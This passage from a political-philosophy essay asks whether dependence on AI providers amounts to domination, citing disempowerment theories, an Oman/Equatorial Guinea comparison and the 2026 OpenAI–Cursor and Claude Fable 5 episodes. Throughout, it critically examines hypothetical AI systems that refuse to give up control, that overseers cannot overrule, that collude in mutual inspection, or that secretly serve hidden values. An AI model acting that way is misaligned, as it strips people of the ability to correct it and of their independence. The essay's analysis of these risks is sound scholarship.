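Rost considers the objection that this result is circular, because a ruler smarter than all humans was bound to fail the standards of theories written for human governments. He replies that the same standards produce mixed results when applied to central banks, emergency powers and sentencing software. This shows that not every powerful institution fails the standards, but not that they are the right ones for a superintelligence. Rost himself thinks that non-domination in this case requires new theory.

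### People who rule through AI

The company that supplies Ana might have human owners who tell its AI systems what to do. Sparrow's point about kindness applies to them as much as to an AI that rules by itself, because kind owners can change their minds. But these owners are no cleverer than Ana, so if nobody can overthrow them, it is because machines do the work of the people who could once have refused to help. As Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment*, governments have always needed soldiers and police, who could disobey an order or stand aside during a revolt, but automated forces might do neither.

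Rost's worry is less serious here, because a court can understand why an owner cut off a critic, even if it needs help to trace how the machines carried out the order. But the court has no way to enforce its judgment. Designers might provide one by building AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, although somebody would then have to decide which orders were unlawful. Human rulers are more dangerous in other ways, because nobody can fix their motives in advance and their heirs may be worse.

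The answer also depends on the theory of domination. Kolodny's ideal, as Pettit quotes it, is "having no other individual as master". Kolodny counts only human beings as superiors, so he would object to the owners but might not have the same objection to an AI that nobody controls. Pettit could object to both. The AI could stop Ana's medicine as easily as the owners could, so she would be no more secure without a human superior, even if she gained some dignity.

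Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could also lose control without any AI or owner seizing it, because companies and states that insisted on human oversight would lose to competitors that didn't. The bakers who had to open on Sundays were in a similar position. Each AI system could do what its user asked while the economy served people less and less, so making every system benevolent towards its user would not be enough to prevent this.

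### When nobody needs human work

Ordinary people have some power over their rulers and employers because those rulers and employers need them. *Digital Domination* (2025) uses Pettit's word "antipower" for what lets people exercise power in return over those who govern them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the influence people exercise on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, from the influence they have because institutions cannot work without them. They think the second kind may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen it disappear. In the United States, for example, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Governments that rely on taxing that labour have a reason to keep workers healthy and educated.

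Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, give two reasons why states and companies look after ordinary people. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten their rulers' hold on power. We can write the self-interested reason to supply somebody as a sum:

gain from supplying a person = what the person produces for the provider + what keeping the person content is worth − the cost of supplying them

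Suppose a state spends 40 a year on each citizen, gets 60 from the citizen's work, and would pay 10 to avoid unrest. It gains 30 per citizen. If machines do all the work and can also prevent any unrest, it loses 40. It may keep paying, but only out of kindness or because something else obliges it to. Drago and Laine say that most people would then have to rely, at best, on "benevolent charity".

Their main evidence comes from states that are funded by oil and minerals and so need little from their citizens. They cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9, while infant deaths in Equatorial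 Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. So a ruler who doesn't need his people may still treat them well, but their welfare depends far more on him.

Drago and Laine accept that incentives alone do not determine how states treat their people. Like Eibl and Hertog, they attribute Oman's generosity partly to the threat of revolt, but they argue that surveillance and autonomous drones could remove that threat. They also discuss Norway, which shares its oil wealth widely but was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Its example suggests that institutions can go on serving people after the state comes to rely less on their taxes. But unlike a fully automated state, Norway still needs human officials, judges and soldiers, who could refuse to take part if a government tried to keep the oil money for itself.

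The sum also gives some reason for hope, because AI could make people much cheaper to supply. If the cost fell from 40 to 1, a provider would need only a little kindness to pay it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that land, energy and raw materials would still be scarce, and that AI-run businesses could outbid people for them. They also see a danger in the obvious remedy of having the state tax the AI industry and pay everyone an income. People would depend less on the industry, but the state would gain power over them just as it came to need them less.

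*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a selfish superintelligence might treat people well, because people who expect it to rob them will produce less for it to take. If it needed zinc, for instance, they could refuse to mine any. It might even give enslaved people education and health care if that raised their output. This argument assumes that human work is still worth something to the AI. If a machine can mine zinc for less than it costs to feed a miner, refusing to mine gives people no leverage. Even if the AI did treat enslaved people well, they would be no freer than the slaves of a kindly master.

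In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict. In these accounts, every change makes the next one worse, while the public hardly fights back. He expects people to organise against AI, or for it, well before it can replace them, and thinks this could slow or reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues mention resistance, but they expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't. Jedlička's objection gives reason to doubt that people will ever have nothing to bargain with, but that position would be no safer if they reached it. Resistance also has to come early, because strikes work only while the strikers' labour is needed.

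### If a baby can depend completely, why can't we?

A defender of benevolent AI could appeal to Kittay's account of infancy. If complete dependence does not harm a well-loved baby, it may seem inconsistent to object when adults depend just as completely on an AI that cares for them.

Luck uses a version of this comparison, citing Gheaus's argument that we could remove parents' power to dominate their children only by giving up more important goods, including adequate care and intimacy. She concludes that children should have the least dominating upbringing compatible with those goods. Luck does not say that adults are like children, and he accepts that children are vulnerable in ways that can justify power over them but not over adults.

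Gheaus's standard counts against Ana's provider. No arrangement would let a newborn control its parents, so caring for it unavoidably involves some domination. Ana, however, could get the same dose from the same machines with a court able to overrule them, unless the machines were too clever for any court to overrule. Even then, being cleverer than Ana would not entitle the AI to run her life. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that whoever knows best has a right to be in charge. Parents decide for a toddler because it cannot yet decide for itself, but Ana is able to make her own decisions.

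The table compares a sole AI provider that nobody controls with two kinds of human care at their best.

| | Infant | Adult with a profound intellectual disability | Humanity under the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long | Childhood | Life | Every generation |
| Outside supervision | Relatives, nurses, courts | Relatives, inspectors, courts | None that could overrule it |
| Carers | Usually several | Several, with others to follow them | One |
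| Aim of the care | Independence | As much self-determination as possible | Whatever the AI chooses |

How long a dependence lasts does not determine whether it is harmful. Kittay's daughter Sesha will need help with everything for as long as she lives, and it would be absurd to say that her care becomes harmful after enough years. But a long dependence does make other faults worse. If the AI's idea of a good life is slightly wrong, several generations will grow up with the mistake, and people may forget that there was ever another way to live.

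Supervision distinguishes parents from the AI more clearly. A nurse who sees bruises on a baby doesn't depend on the baby's parents for her own food, so she can report them without fear. But every person who might inspect the AI depends on it. Other AI systems could inspect it instead, and Rost suggests that several systems checking one another might prevent a single failure from causing everything to fail. They would also give people more than one carer. But they would protect people only if they didn't share the same faults or collude.

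A pet owner and a parent can be equally loving but have different aims. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) describes how people bred dogs, sheep and horses to suit human needs, and treat pets almost as persons but livestock as tools. An owner doesn't expect a dog to manage alone one day, but parents would seriously wrong a healthy child by keeping it helpless so that it never left. People could end up as pets even if an AI didn't plan it. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes hypothetical "happy slaves" who let an AI choose their dinners, partners and votes because deciding is tiring.

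A benevolent AI could resist such requests and teach people to manage without it, much as the students' chatbot gave hints instead of answers. But good parents also give up control. A grown woman can leave home, and if her parents try to lock her in, the police will let her out. An AI might teach people to run every hospital in the world and still be able to close any of them. People would then no longer need its care, but they would have no outside authority to turn to if it refused to give up control.

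## What does reliance on today's AI companies show?

Nothing like Ana's company exists yet. But many people use AI models in their daily work, and companies and governments have already taken some of those models away.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a program developers use to write software, with a choice of AI models from several companies. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, finished buying Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated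 OpenAI's terms of service. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI.

The developers who used Cursor had done nothing wrong. They had about two and a half months to prepare. OpenAI described this as the maximum notice in its contract, so it could apparently have given them less. It recognised that they would be most affected and promised to support them, but offered them no way to contest the decision.

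Cursor's users did have alternatives. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), they could connect Cursor to their own OpenAI accounts, though they would pay separately and some features, such as autocomplete, would not work with OpenAI's models. They could also install OpenAI's coding tool Codex inside Cursor, or switch to another company's model. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of its users' traffic, as The Indian Express reported in *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, promptly promised more computing power for its models in Cursor.

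Truell complained that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", but OpenAI was never quite neutral, since its Codex competes with Cursor. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, describes the decision as turning model access into a competitive tool. Outsiders cannot tell how much competition influenced OpenAI's decision, and its stated reason may well have been the real one. But a provider that competes with its own customers has a reason to refuse them that a farmer selling wheat to a bakery lacks.

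OpenAI did not carry out its plan. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed Cursor "Grok Build". Grok Build's users kept OpenAI's models and gained Astra, the advanced model that OpenAI had said in August it would withhold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the deal also strengthens the protections on how people can use the models and their outputs.

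OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic reports speculation from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI might want the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX might want to protect a product that had cost it $60 billion. If so, the developers kept their models because two large companies needed each other. Ana's company needs nobody, so it would have no such reason to reconsider.

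### The order to suspend Claude Fable 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. According to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier AI model.

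Users got no notice before Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and quotes Anthropic's apology to its customers. Users could switch to Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, or to a rival's.

The government was apparently worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limit what a model will do. Anthropic obeyed but disputed the grounds. It said that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a jailbreak (quoted in The Tech Portal, *US Govt asks Anthropic to cut access for its latest Fable 5*, 2026). The officials may have known more than they told the company. Access to Fable 5 later returned.

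Here the provider wanted to continue the service and an outside authority stopped it. A company that must obey such orders is not a unilateral provider, and people who fear unilateral providers should be glad that someone can overrule the company. Anthropic itself had recently called for a global framework that would let governments pause dangerous AI systems. But the government's intervention gave users no more control over the service. Americans could at least vote against the government later, while a programmer in Brazil could not, even though the order was aimed at people like her.

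Some of the affected businesses may not have known that they relied on Fable 5. The National Law Review advised companies to search their internal tools and customer systems for software that used the model, especially software that switched to the newest version automatically.

### A single user and an old model

A company can also refuse to serve one person. In 2024 Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would run for mayor, and OpenAI blocked his access to prevent this. *Digital Domination* objects that the company removed a potential candidate from an election. That seems a little overstated, since OpenAI could not stop Miller from running himself or from building a chatbot with another company's model. Many people would also agree that a chatbot should not be mayor. But if only one company had made such models, its decision about who could use them in politics would have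 been final.

Rival companies are less help to people who want one particular model. In August 2025 OpenAI removed its older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, although the company considered the new model better, and within days OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. People who had grown used to GPT-4o's manner could find many other capable models, but these might not replace it for them, just as a new carer might do every task and still not replace the carer someone had lost.

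### How close is this to a sole provider?

The table compares Ana's company with the AI companies of 2026.

| Ana's company | Today's AI companies |
|---|---|
| Supplies everything she uses | Each supplies a few services, mostly software |
| Has no rivals | Several rivals, and models that people can run themselves |
| Needs nothing from recipients | Need customers as a group, but hardly any one user |
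| Sets its terms alone | Mostly do so for individuals, but large customers can bargain |
| Answers to nobody | Answer to courts and governments, which may not act for users |

Competition makes the biggest difference. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. Anyone can download an open model's files, and its maker cannot take back copies people have already downloaded. If every company with a closed model refused to serve a developer, she could still use an open model about as good as the best closed models of four months earlier, though she might have to rent powerful computers to run it. She would be much closer to the household with ten suppliers, which lost little when one refused it, than to the household with one.

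However, the length of the lag doesn't measure how useful the missing abilities are. If the ability to find a certain kind of software fault appeared only two months ago, the developer loses it altogether until the open models catch up. She can keep using the copy on her computer, but she depends on somebody continuing to publish new models, and nobody is obliged to do so.

Rival companies may also rely on the same source. According to the report Clubic cites, Anthropic already pays SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres. A Cursor user who lost OpenAI's models could turn to Anthropic, but Anthropic partly relies on the company that owns Cursor. SpaceX would lose a lot of income by cutting Anthropic off. A government has less to lose, and Washington could send an order like the one in June to several American companies on the same day. It would have more difficulty reaching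 copies of open models that are already abroad.

### Changing a service without withdrawing it

A company can also change how a service affects its users without cutting them off. *Digital Domination*, by Matthew Hamilton, argues that the algorithms that choose adverts and social media posts already dominate people in this way. In an experiment that Facebook helped with, researchers made some people's feeds more positive or more negative, and those people's own posts then changed in the same direction. Users had no way to hold the company to account for this power. Some recent research suggests that fears about the harm these algorithms do were exaggerated, but Hamilton thinks the companies dominate their users even if they never misuse their power.

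Hamilton's everyday example is less convincing. A man shopping for an engagement ring hides his browsing because adverts for rings might appear on a shared screen and spoil the surprise. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master. But Hamilton also accepts Pettit's view that unjust interference is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen somebody's choices. His example is a metro passenger who unknowingly takes another person's favourite seat, which wrongs nobody. The advertiser doesn't seem to interfere unjustly either, since it isn't trying to spoil the surprise. The Facebook experiment is a better example because somebody deliberately changed what people saw.

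Hamilton gives two answers to the obvious objection that unhappy users can leave. Some services are so widespread that avoiding them would mean nearly giving up the internet, even for work. And people who do leave must still live under politicians whom the remaining users help to elect. The first answer does not yet apply to most AI models, as shown by the developers who could choose between several. The second applies whichever company one chooses, and even to people who have never used a chatbot, since their mayor may ask one for advice every morning.

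Others think algorithms could make people freer. Hamilton discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that an algorithm has no will of its own and so cannot dominate anyone, and that it could replace officials whose decisions vary with their mood or prejudices. But they add that people must be able to contest its decisions. A bank's loan algorithm, for instance, may only be carrying out the bank's wishes. If a fixed program decided benefit claims, the official who could stop a claimant's benefit on a hunch would have less discretion, but whoever could rewrite the program would have more.

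The philosophers Matthieu Queloz and Benjamin Lang disagree about a more intimate service, the personalised AI advisers Lang proposed, which would learn a user's values and reason with the user about what to do. Queloz, drawing on the political theorist Judith Shklar, thinks liberal societies should prioritise preventing the worst evils over achieving the greatest good. The evil he fears is that somebody will use the advisers to manipulate people in a weaker position. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that his design gives outsiders almost no way to influence an adviser, because once it belongs to a user, it would take in information from that user alone. Its makers would still have to build in some views, such as basic logic and a theory of how people's values change, but they could disclose them.

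This answers the worry only if the company builds the adviser that way and doesn't change it later. Lang accepts that making companies comply is a separate problem, and that it would be hard to check whether an adviser secretly served somebody else's values. For a republican, this is most of the problem, because a user whose adviser stays honest only by its maker's choice is in much the same position as the slave of a kind master.

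Queloz also points out that the adviser would remember far more than its user. If she said that she no longer cared about her career, it could reply that she had felt differently on 132 earlier occasions. Lang agrees that she would find this hard to resist, and thinks it should be hard. He compares it to hearing the same thing from thirty close friends and relatives, or finding the pattern in her own journal.

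The comparison with friends seems doubtful. Thirty people have separate memories, so if one is lying, the others may say so. The adviser is one source, however many occasions it cites, and a company that could alter its memory could alter its record of all 132. The journal is a better comparison, because she can read it herself. The adviser would have much less power over her if she could inspect its records and take them to a rival. If she could not, leaving would become harder every year, since a new adviser might be just as clever but would not know her.

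Queloz's last objection is that such advisers may turn political problems into personal ones. A warehouse worker who complains of exhaustion might get advice about sleep when he needs a union. Lang answers that this depends on what the worker values, and that an adviser that pushed politics on him would no longer be personal. But people who have never thought of acting together may not ask about it, and acting together is often how weaker people get a provider to change its terms. Lang supports letting the public contest the rules advisers follow, but has reservations about how much democratic control Queloz wants.

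### Safe systems and secure supply

Laws on AI mostly protect people from dangerous systems and do little to protect them from losing useful ones. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It can demand information, fine companies and, if necessary, order a model off the market. These powers make companies more accountable for what their models do, but do not oblige them to keep serving anyone. An order to withdraw a model could also leave users without one they relied on.

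The White House accord of September 2026 has a similar purpose. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that month that six technology companies had agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a user who lost a service could not enforce it anyway.

Europe also has rules to help customers switch between cloud services. But according to the summary of an earlier article by Constantin, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), they protect customers who leave a provider, not those whose provider drops them. Easier switching is little help to customers who wanted to stay. Their main protection is then whatever their contract provides, and Cursor's users had to rely on a contract between two other parties.

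Smith's tenant was safe with one landlord because he had a long lease and a court to enforce it. AI companies could give their users similar security by promising a fixed notice period and listing the grounds on which they may refuse service. A hospital that had built a model into its records system would need longer notice than someone who used it to plan holidays.

Long notice would be a bad rule for a dangerous model, because it would give people months to misuse it. In a case like Fable 5, review would have to come after the suspension. A government could stop the model at once but would then have to justify the order in writing, within days, to a court that could reverse it. American users might get a right to this review from their own legislature. *Digital Domination* recommends supranational institutions to deal with companies that operate across borders, and the programmer in Brazil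 would also need one to deal with a foreign government.
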